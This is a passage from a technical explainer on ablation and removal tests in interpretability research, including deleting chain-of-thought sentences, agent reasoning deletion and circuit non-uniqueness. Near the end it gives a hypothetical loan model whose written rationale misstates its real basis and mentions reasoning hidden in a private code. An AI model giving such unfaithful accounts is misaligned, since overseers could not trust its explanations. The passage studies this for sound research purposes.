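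The check supports a narrower conclusion. A third of the circuits have just 10 connections, and the smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time. Their answers are nearly random, so they couldn't agree much beyond chance. At the other extreme, accuracy reaches 95% and raw agreement 92%. The low kappa there means the circuits' few mistakes fall on different examples, which could happen even if they shared most of a mechanism. The study also covers just one task in one small model. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

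### The minimum for judging a drop

A usable report of a drop can be short. An invented example:

Mean ablation of three heads lowered the average margin from 3.5 to 1.1 on 500 prompts not used to choose the heads. The margin fell on 94% of prompts, and accuracy fell from 99% to 81%. Removing each of 200 sets of three heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, lowered the margin by 0 to 0.4. On two other tasks with similar intact margins, removing the original three heads lowered the margin by 0.2 and 0.3. On the main task, resampling instead of mean ablation lowered the margin by 2.1.

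The intact model's margin and accuracy show whether the measure had room to fall, and the share of prompts shows whether the average combines opposite effects. The range of the controls matters more than their mean, as the Qwen layers show. If a report omits results on the other tasks, readers can accept that the model depends on the heads for this output, but they have no grounds for naming the heads after the task.

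## Removing steps from written reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers can treat each sentence of this text as a component and remove it, much as they would remove an attention head. They often don't need access to the weights, and unlike an activation, a sentence can be deleted without putting anything in its place. But a sentence may affect the answer either directly, because the model reads it while producing the answer, or indirectly, because it led the model to write later sentences that contain the answer. A removal test can detect the indirect effect only if it lets those later sentences change.

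### Six ways to remove a sentence

One problem in *Thought Anchors* asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model there starts by pursuing the answer 20, which is wrong. A short correct solution could read:

1. Five base-16 digits at four bits each would make 20 bits.
2. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it takes only three bits.
3. That gives 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 bits.

A researcher could remove sentence 2 in any of these ways:

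| Removal mode | What the model works from | What happens to later sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Sentences 1 and 3 | They stay fixed and may repeat the lost content, as sentence 3 does |
| Block attention to it | All three sentences, but later tokens cannot attend to sentence 2 | The words stay fixed and may repeat the lost content; internal values change |
| Corrupt it | Sentence 2 with "two bits" in place of "three bits" | They stay fixed and contradict the false statement, or diverge if the model writes on from it |
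| Truncate the chain | Sentence 1 and a demand for an immediate answer, compared with the same demand after sentence 2 | They disappear |
| Resample | Sentence 1, after which the model writes a new second sentence and continues | They diverge, but may arrive at the same content |
| Unlearn it | The question, with weights trained to suppress what sentence 2 states | The altered model writes new ones, or none if it must answer at once |

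If sentence 3 stays fixed, the model can copy "19" from it, even if the model could not have written sentence 3 without sentence 2. If the model continues freely, it may convert the number to decimal, get 419,430, place this between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and answer 19 again. In either case, sentence 2 may still have contributed to the original solution.

### Deletion from a finished chain

Suppose a model adds eight numbers by writing the running total after each one, and it needs each total to write the next. The eighth total is the answer. If a researcher deletes one of the first seven totals from the finished chain, the answer is still there, and if they delete the eighth, the model can recover it by adding the last number to the seventh total. So deleting any one total may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model used all of them to reach it.

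Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences in a new prompt, and recorded whether the answer changed. *Step necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that recover the answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question.

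| Model | Necessity / sufficiency, positive or negative reviews | Necessity / sufficiency, school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% / 96.7% | 3.6% / 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a chain "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and has a step necessity above 20%. A chain that meets only the accuracy threshold is "scaffolding", and one that meets neither is "decorative". They conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine.

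The figures for o4-mini on reviews are doubtful. There are only two possible answers, positive and negative, so guessing would recover the original one about half the time, but o4-mini recovered it from a single sentence in 1.6% of cases. Shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time, and it seems unlikely that a new order would reverse nearly every answer. Empty or unreadable replies would produce the same numbers. A parsing error of this kind had already occurred in the study, giving Claude Opus a step necessity of 73% on topic classification, which fell to 3.5% after correction.

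Other models' high sufficiency scores are also weak evidence about their reasoning. The prompt includes the review, so GPT-5.4 could judge the review directly and ignore the sentence.

### Two arguments about answer changes

Basu and Chakraborty argue that a changed answer is evidence that the deleted step carried information. They measure this information as

I(sᵢ ; y | x, all other steps)

which is how much step sᵢ reveals about the answer y to someone who already knows the question x and the rest of the chain.

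The inference doesn't hold for this measure. A changed answer shows that the deleted step had functional influence, but the step may still have carried no information in this sense. The study ran its models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The same question x then always produces the same chain, so sᵢ adds no information once x is known, and the measure is zero for every step even if deleting it changes the answer. Random sampling would only partly solve this. A sentence such as "Let me work through this" could appear in every chain and carry no information, yet deleting it might still change the answer, just as zeroing the constant massive activations disrupts the model.

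Their other argument addresses the objection that redundancy could explain low step necessity. They argue that if a model has k independent pathways, each sufficient to reach the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so step necessity can be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on reviews, they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000. They reject redundancy as an explanation because judging a review doesn't require that many pathways.

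The inequality gives an upper bound on the number of pathways, k, not a lower one. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a rate of 0.1% allows any number of pathways up to 1,000. Even two pathways can overdetermine the answer and make step necessity exactly zero. Suppose sentences 1 to 3 lead to the answer by one method and sentences 4 to 6 by another. Deleting any one sentence leaves the other method intact, so no single removal changes the answer.

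The same reasoning undermines their estimate that MiniMax's 37% corresponds to about three pathways. A rate between 0 and 1 doesn't measure the number of pathways, and when deleting a single sentence flips an answer, no other sufficient pathway avoided that sentence.

One of two sufficient pathways might also lead directly from the question to the answer, bypassing the written reasoning. Removing the whole chain can distinguish this from a second method inside the chain, which deleting single sentences can't do. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55 percentage points more accurate with a chain than without one, despite a step necessity of 3.6%. On reviews, the chain made almost no difference to its accuracy. "Decorative" is therefore a reasonable description of the chains for reviews, but the low step necessity on maths is compatible with a chain full of useful, repeated content.

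Basu and Chakraborty say that in such cases the structure of the chain helps but its content doesn't. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 2% to 96% with a chain. Without a chain, the model also scored only 3% on reviews, and three prompt formats didn't help. They conclude that the model cannot answer without reasoning. But a model that cannot judge reviews should still get about half right by guessing, so it more likely failed to give a readable answer.

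### Null results for single sentences

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, avoided some of these problems by choosing questions that the model needs a chain to answer. They used five open models and two sets of challenging maths problems, and kept a problem only if the model failed at least four times out of five when it had to answer at once. They then intervened on one sentence at a time in four ways:

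- deleting it
- replacing it with filler of the same length, beginning "Let me think..."
- replacing it with a paraphrase
- replacing its activations with their average over ten other chains in which they had inserted the same sentence

These changes rarely had a meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, and their choice of problems supports that explanation, because the model needed the chain as a whole to solve them. Deletion and filler generally disturbed the activations of later sentences more than the other two changes did, but the pattern did not reveal distinct types of step.

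These results conflict with the 91% step necessity of DeepSeek-R1-32B, which belongs to the same family as three of the five models. The two studies used different problems and procedures. Nikankin and colleagues left the edited chain in place and made the model answer immediately. Basu and Chakraborty quoted the remaining sentences in a new prompt, and a reasoning model may start reasoning again in response. On GSM8K, their parser took the last number in the reply as the answer, which may not be the model's final answer if the reply stops midway. These differences may explain the conflict, though that is a guess. The disagreement is large enough that neither rate should be treated as typical of reasoning models.

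Removing many sentences together had a much larger effect than removing any one sentence, which rarely mattered. As a preparatory step, Nikankin and colleagues deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was sufficient on its own. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the larger problem set, 2,808 chains were correct and necessary, but only 938 of them, about a third, still led to the right answer after this deletion.

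They searched each surviving chain for a small set of sentences that is enough to produce the answer. They cut the chain at the point where the model could first answer reliably, then tried removing the remaining sentences one by one. They kept a removal if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained reasonably probable under the model. The probability condition is partly meant to avoid off-distribution states, and it also prevents "the answer is 45" from counting as a complete solution to a hard problem.

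The cores contained on average 18–31% of the sentences up to the cut when gradients determined the order of removal, and 22–33% when the order was random, so the gradients helped only a little. If a chain contains two sufficient methods, the search can discard either one, depending on the order of removal, so a core is not a record of what the model used.

### Effects of one sentence on another

In the chain of running totals, deleting the fourth total doesn't change the final answer, but it may make the fifth total look unmotivated. A test that scores later sentences can detect this. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a test, called AttriCoT. It divides the question, the chain and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit, keeps all the other text, and measures how probable the model now finds each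 later unit. With Sₜ for the average log-probability of the tokens in unit t given the text before it, AttriCoT fits

Sₜ ≈ γₜ + sum over earlier units τ of β(τ, t) · (1 if τ is present, 0 if removed)

The coefficient β(τ, t) is the influence of unit τ on unit t. In the default version, which removes each unit once, the fit has a simple solution if one leaves out the optional penalty on large coefficients:

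β(τ, t) = Sₜ(intact) − Sₜ(τ removed)

This is a necessity score whose output utility is the log-probability of a particular later sentence. For each unit tested, a single forward pass scores all the later units, so a chain of 100 units needs about 100 passes.

Wei and colleagues call this influence *local* because it concerns only the chain that the model wrote. In the binary-digits example, removing sentence 2 would probably make "3 + 4 × 4" less likely, so AttriCoT would count sentence 2 as an influence on sentence 3. It wouldn't show that the model might otherwise have converted the number to decimal.

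Redundancy is also a problem for the linear formula. Suppose a later sentence has a log-probability of −0.1 if either of two earlier sentences is present and −3.1 if both are missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0, and the formula predicts that removing both would also change nothing. A second version of AttriCoT adds randomly chosen pairs of removals. Fitting the formula to all four combinations in this example gives each sentence a score of 1.5, which shows that they matter jointly. However, this version tests only as many pairs as there are units, so with 144 units, the chance of testing any particular pair is about 1.4%.

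*Thought Anchors* also scores pairs of sentences, but by blocking attention. It prevents every later token from attending to a chosen sentence, in all layers and heads, and measures the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions for later tokens. Unlike deleting the sentence, which shifts the later text forward, blocking keeps every token in position, but it produces attention patterns that the model never learned to handle.

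*Thought Anchors* describes the blocked-attention score as a direct effect. It is direct in that the words between the two sentences can't change. But the model recomputes its internal values for those words without access to the blocked sentence, so the score still includes effects that pass through those values.

On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues report that AttriCoT improves on the attention-blocking method by up to 15–30%, depending on the model. They measure the area under a perturbation curve, which tracks how the model's output changes as one perturbs units in order of their scores. This is good evidence that AttriCoT better predicts the effects of such perturbations. But the measure may favour a method whose scores already come from deletions, and it doesn't test what would happen if the model could rewrite the later text.

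### Resampling and truncation

*Thought Anchors* tests this by resampling. The main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten maths problems that it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, the study took one chain that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model wrote 100 new continuations starting just before it, so an average chain required more than 14,000 continuations.

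A new continuation may begin with the same idea in other words, which wouldn't test the sentence at all. The score therefore uses only continuations whose first sentence differs enough in meaning:

importance of Sᵢ = KL( answers when a different sentence replaces Sᵢ ‖ answers when Sᵢ stays )

This is a total effect, because everything after the sentence can change. But the filter can leave few continuations to compare. If the model writes nearly the same sentence in 97 of 100 attempts, only three remain, and those three may be unusual in other ways too.

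The study also used truncation. It stopped the model before and after each sentence, forced a final answer 100 times at each point, and compared the two sets of answers. Calculations had the largest effects under truncation, while planning and backtracking sentences (such as those beginning "Wait...") had larger effects than calculations under resampling. A calculation changes the answer the model would give if stopped there, but if the plan already calls for that calculation, a model allowed to continue will do it anyway, so removing it has less effect under resampling. Truncation can miss the effect of an early plan, because if the plan helps only after a calculation near the end, the answers forced just before and just after the plan may be equally bad.

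These scores are not close substitutes for one another. Receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few sentences, attend most to sentences involving planning, uncertainty and checking. But the attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its resampling effect on later sentences. The two rankings share about 5% of their variation, so attention received is a poor guide to how later sentences change when the model writes a different sentence.

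The pairwise scores from blocked attention had a similarly low rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total. *Thought Anchors* counts this as support for both methods. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. But two measures could also correlate this well just because both give higher scores to neighbouring sentences on the same topic, so the correlation is weak evidence that either method is valid.

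### Corruption and unlearning

Corrupting a sentence can show that the model uses it, because a changed number may reappear in later steps or in the answer. But this doesn't measure how well the model would do without the sentence, because the false statement also causes spoofing. If later steps stay fixed, they also contradict the corrupted sentence, and the answer depends on which the model follows. In the binary-digits example, the model could use the corrupted "two bits" and answer 18, or use the last sentence and answer 19.

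Basu and Chakraborty cite a study in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after 70–85% of the chain. A simple explanation may be that many chains have already stated the answer by then. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, models could, on average, answer reliably after 34–64% of the chain.

Basu and Chakraborty mention a method called FUR, which changes a model's weights to make it unlearn individual reasoning steps. A model can still work out that "the leading 6 is 110 in binary" after that sentence is deleted from its written reasoning, but successful unlearning would remove this ability. If the answer then changed, this would show that the model depends on the knowledge, but not that it read the sentence, because it might use the knowledge without writing it down. Unlearning may also damage related abilities, such as converting other digits to binary.

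### Erasing the whole chain

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long its input. Writing a token and reading it back lets the model continue from an intermediate result. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fixed depth to prove a limit on what a model can do without written reasoning. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy on that task that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach.

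The theorem covers any replacement for the chain that ignores the chain's content and is itself easy to compute, such as filler or a restatement of the question. After such a replacement,

accuracy without the chain's content ≤ ceiling of the task

The proof is that producing the filler takes a fixed number of layers, and so does the forward pass that reads it and answers. Together they form one computation of fixed depth, which can't do better than the best computation of that depth. This holds for every transformer, regardless of its training.

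To test the bound, He and colleagues used tasks with known ceilings. In one, the model reads a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations (formally, elements of the mathematical group A₅) and must give the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, and for long lists the ceiling is about the guessing rate of 1/60, or 0.0167. (For transformers of ordinary precision, this depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits.) Small transformers trained to write the orientation after each rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced these written steps, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188.

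A model's accuracy can fall to chance when its chain is removed even if the task doesn't require a chain. He and colleagues ran the same test on addition modulo 60, where one pass is enough and the upper limit on accuracy is 1. Transformers trained without a chain solved it, but those trained with one fell to 1/60 when it was removed, because they had learned to rely on it. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a particular model may perform far below it.

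Nobody knows the ceilings of ordinary maths benchmarks. On MATH-500, one of the two problem sets that Nikankin and colleagues also used, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60. The structure or length of a chain, without its content, is clearly not enough to maintain these models' accuracy. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it about as much as erasing the chain.

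It would be a mistake to conclude that the order of the reasoning doesn't matter. A finished chain usually contains a sentence that states the answer, and the model can find that sentence wherever it is. Results from truncation fit this account. The table is for Qwen3-32B on AIME24, a set of competition problems:

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appears in the kept part |
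|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

He and colleagues also prove that a computation of fixed depth can read the answer from the finished chain as accurately as the model does. All the long sequential work therefore happens while the model is writing the chain, so deleting a sentence afterwards tests only how the model reads the answer from it.

### Agents that lose their past reasoning

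An agent alternates between reasoning, acting (for example by running a command) and reading the result. If a researcher deletes some of its earlier reasoning, its next action may change, and so may everything it observes afterwards. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, they edited the reasoning the agent had just written but kept its actions and their results. The agent could still write new reasoning before each action.

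| Past reasoning deleted | Average reward, 80 tasks | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.627 | |
| Random 5% of tokens | 0.680 | −53.5% |
| Random 10% | 0.676 | −60.3% |
| Random 20% | 0.676 | −43.8% |
| Random 40% | 0.676 | −51.0% |
| The most predictable 80% of text blocks | 0.738 | −17.0% |
| All | 0.718 | −62.9% |

Deleting all past reasoning raised the reward from 0.627 to 0.718, so the past reasoning has a necessity score of −0.091. Deleting 10% of the reasoning reduced computation, measured in tokens, more than deleting 20% did. Wang and colleagues call this *trajectory amplification*. A small edit can lead to a different command, a different result and a different number of further steps, so its effect on the whole run need not be proportional to the amount of text deleted.

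This evidence is too weak to justify having agents delete all their written reasoning. Random deletion at rates from 5% to 40% always improved the reward by about the same amount, which suggests that an unusually poor baseline run may explain part of the gain. The gains from full deletion were also uneven, with security tasks rising by 23 points on a 100-point scale and web tasks by 10, while coding hardly changed. When the team deleted predictable blocks on all 260 tasks, the average rose only from 0.699 to 0.718. Security again rose by 23 points, but the other three areas all fell.

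In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues held the rest of the agent's situation fixed and scored how it continued. Deleting past reasoning made its continuations worse, with the score falling from 0.872 with the full history to 0.760 without the latest reasoning and 0.675 without any. The two experiments use different scores, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable, but the results are compatible because past reasoning can help with the next decision and still lead to a worse run overall.

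Deleted content can also remain available outside the text. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning no longer changed the score. In another case, the team hid an error message that the agent had already seen, and the agent recovered the information by running another command that produced the same error.

### Deleting nodes from an argument graph

Some reasoning is written as an explicit graph, where each node is a claim and each edge marks one claim as supporting or attacking another. If a fixed rule computes the verdict from the graph, one can delete a node and its edges, apply the rule again, and measure exactly how the verdict changes. The effects of deleting nodes one at a time don't always sum to the effect of deleting them together.

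Suppose two claims support a conclusion with strengths p and q, and the rule combines them as p + q − pq, like the earlier function a + b − ab. With p = q = 0.8, the conclusion has strength 0.96. Deleting either claim alone lowers it to 0.80, a drop of 0.16. Deleting both lowers it to 0, a drop of 0.96, which is three times the sum of the separate drops.

Attacks can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose an objection would halve the strength of the conclusion, but a rebuttal cancels the objection completely. Deleting only the rebuttal lets the objection take effect, which lowers the conclusion's strength from 0.96 to 0.48. Deleting the objection, or both steps together, leaves the strength at 0.96. The rebuttal is necessary only while the objection is present, so no single number describes its importance in every context.

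These numbers are exact for the rule but not for the language models that may have written the claims. If a model wrote the rebuttal in response to the objection, it would have written something else, or nothing, without the objection. But deleting the objection from the finished graph leaves the rebuttal in place, just as deleting a sentence from a finished chain of reasoning leaves the rest in place.

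### Text that a model uses and text that describes its computation

A sentence may give a false account of how a model reached its answer, even if every removal test shows that the answer depends on that sentence. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might write "The applicant's income is stable" whenever the postcode belongs to a favoured area, and approve the loan whenever that sentence appears. Deleting the sentence would reverse the decision, so the model does use it, even though the sentence is about income and the decision depends on the postcode.

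A written step can also be accurate but unnecessary. A model might add two numbers in a single forward pass by carrying digits, give the answer, and then correctly explain how it carried them. Deleting the explanation wouldn't change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty treat step necessity as a measure of faithfulness, which conflates necessity with accuracy. He et al. are more careful and note that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or even readable. A model could write its intermediate results in a private code, and erasing them would do just as much damage as erasing readable ones.

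A researcher can expose the false explanation by changing the application, but not by removing the sentence about income. They could change the postcode and keep the income the same, then do the reverse. If the sentence and the decision both change with the postcode rather than the income, the explanation is wrong, even if removing the sentence changes the decision.

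## What a measured drop identifies and what it leaves open

In the loan example, a researcher could measure exactly how deleting the sentence about income changes the decision and still not learn that the decision depends on the postcode. Similarly, the effect of an attention head or neuron can be computed exactly without showing what else the model's output depends on.

### Two senses of identification

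Evidence identifies the answer to a question if it rules out every answer but one, so what a drop identifies depends on the question. For example, we might ask how far the average logit difference on 500 given prompts falls when we set a certain head to zero. This question has exactly one answer, which anyone with the weights can compute by running each prompt twice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions determine the result of any intervention.

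Such a question also has one answer when text is sampled, but researchers can only estimate it. Suppose a model answers correctly in 70 of 100 continuations with a sentence in place and in 60 of 100 without it. The drop is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 23. If 10,000 continuations of each kind gave the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 8.7 to 11.3.

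*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the effect of an intervention from the mechanism behind a behaviour, which consists of the parts that produce it and how they work together. The effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, but a large effect from one component doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Repeating the same test on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the effect but doesn't solve this problem.

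### Influence relative to a test

A measured drop establishes functional influence. A component A has functional influence on an output measure U, under removal mode r and on a set of inputs D, if replacing A according to r changes U on at least one input in D. A claim of functional influence that leaves out r, U or D is incomplete, and may be true for one choice and false for another.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero lowered the right option's margin over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed two other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing them lowered the margin by 24% on ten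 new questions. But replacing their values with values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most about 1%.

Zeroing the neurons therefore affects the answer, while resampling them hardly does. Their activations barely vary between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. They supply a useful constant, like the massive activations described earlier, and there is no sign that they carry information about Paris.

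Removal modes can also agree closely, as they did for the circuits that Li and Subramani removed, so a researcher has to try more than one to learn whether they agree.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), Tian and Pearl define three quantities for a cause X and an outcome Y, each either present (1) or absent (0). The first arises when lawyers ask whether a patient would have stayed healthy without exposure to a chemical. For an ablation, X = 1 means that the component is intact, and Y = 1 means that the answer is right. Y₁ is the outcome with the component intact, and Y₀ is the outcome with it ablated.

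- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), is the chance that a right answer from the intact model would have been wrong without the component.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is the chance that restoring the component would correct a wrong answer from the ablated model.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is the chance that the answer is right with the component and wrong without it.

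Here are invented results for 100 prompts:

| | Right when ablated | Wrong when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Right when intact | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong when intact | 10 | 10 |

The ablation makes 20 of the 80 correct answers wrong, so PN = 0.25. Restoring the component corrects 20 of the 30 answers that are wrong after the ablation, so PS = 0.67. PNS is 0.20. The necessity score, with accuracy as the output utility, is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. This score equals PNS minus the share of answers that the ablation corrects, so it understates how often the component matters whenever the ablation corrects any answers.

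If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't recover PN. Tian and Pearl proved bounds on PNS, which *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates. For an ablation, they reduce to

max(0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0))

If a model's accuracy is 80% with the part intact and 70% with it ablated, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and the probability of necessity (PN) lies between 0.125 and 0.375. A researcher who records the result for each prompt under both conditions can calculate both probabilities exactly.

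Sampled text doesn't reveal the exact probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that a successful continuation would have failed without a given sentence. If a model is right in 70% of continuations with the sentence and 60% without it, PN for that prompt lies between 0.14 and 0.57. Further sampling will not narrow this range, because nobody can observe what a particular successful continuation would have become without the sentence. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs adds an assumption about what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues require a model of what stays fixed, and this requirement therefore matters more for sampled text than for a single forward pass.

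A high PS is a weaker condition than sufficiency in the usual interpretability sense. PS describes the effect of restoring one component to an otherwise intact model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* instead tests sufficiency by inserting a component's clean value into a run on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the earlier function y = ab, *a* meets the first standard but not the second.

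### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small model that has no unique circuit under the usual test. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes copy it, so A = X and B = X. The output, Y = A or B, is 1 if at least one node is 1, so Y = X.

A candidate circuit is any subset of the two nodes, and the test sets every node outside the circuit to 0. The first column of results shows ordinary runs, and the other columns show runs with the input at 0 and one node forced to 1.

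| | Ordinary runs | A forced to 1, X = 0 | B forced to 1, X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Y = X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | Y = X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | Y = X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | Y = X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, match the model perfectly on ordinary runs. {A} and {B} are tied for the smallest. Swapping the two nodes doesn't change the model, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between {A} and {B}. Interventions on single nodes rule out both, because only {A, B} matches the model in every column.

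Removals also decide between the candidate circuits here, provided that each candidate has to predict their results. With X = 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1 because B is still 1. If A alone produced the output, it would have dropped to 0, so the result refutes circuit {A}.

Adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of circuits that match perfectly. In this model, we know which interventions to add. In a large network, some pathways may matter only in certain contexts, and the earlier proof about dormant backups describes a case where removing one part at a time would not reveal such a pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit, until someone finds interventions that distinguish between them.

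### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

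One neuron can have several descriptions because its activation is a continuous number. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.2 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.6. Later neurons rule out some of these descriptions, but many combinations remain possible.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit and a larger one that contains it count separately, as {A} and {A, B} did, and two thresholds on one neuron may describe the same activity at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues' second search provides stronger evidence, because they intervened on the neurons and compared the results with those of a proposed algorithm. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed this test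 perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Large language models have far more components than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the results don't show which effect would be larger in them.

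The team also examined the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least that many.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a pretrained language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. It used questions that combine two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate fact is that the main character is Simba.

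For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") for 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons did not have this effect for any question.

Flipping an answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the data had been seen.

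In the A-or-B model, either node can sustain the output alone, whereas here changing either subset is enough to overturn the answer. That can happen without separate pathways. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the margin is 2, any five of them flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two non-overlapping groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, so this arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. If so, disjoint subsets that flip an answer are weak evidence of two mechanisms.

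The flip does not show that the neurons hold the name "Simba" either. Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-fact question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85–92% of its original size, depending on the model. Part of the effect must therefore be general disruption of the answer.

### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

The output can depend on component *b*, and *b* on component *a*, without the output depending on *a*. Mueller retells an example of this by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway.

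A network can have the same structure. Let the output be 3 − *a* + *b*, where *b* copies *a* and *a* = 1, so the intact output is 3. Setting *b* to 0 lowers the output to 2. Setting *a* to 0 also makes *b* 0, so the output stays at 3.

Mueller cites two conditions by Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if *b* depends on *a* and the output depends on *b*, then the output depends on *a*. Every path from *a* to the output must pass through *b*, and *a* must be able to bring about every value of *b*. The example violates the first condition, since *a* also affects the output directly. An ablation can violate the second by giving *b* a value that *a* never causes. Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most neurons and heads, because many paths bypass any given neuron or head and many other components influence its value.

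A connection in a circuit diagram is therefore evidence about the two components it joins, not about the whole route to the output. For the same reason, a search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can miss how the model builds an intermediate result. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the output measure, he found a chain leading up to it, from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

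### Removal and patching as separate tests

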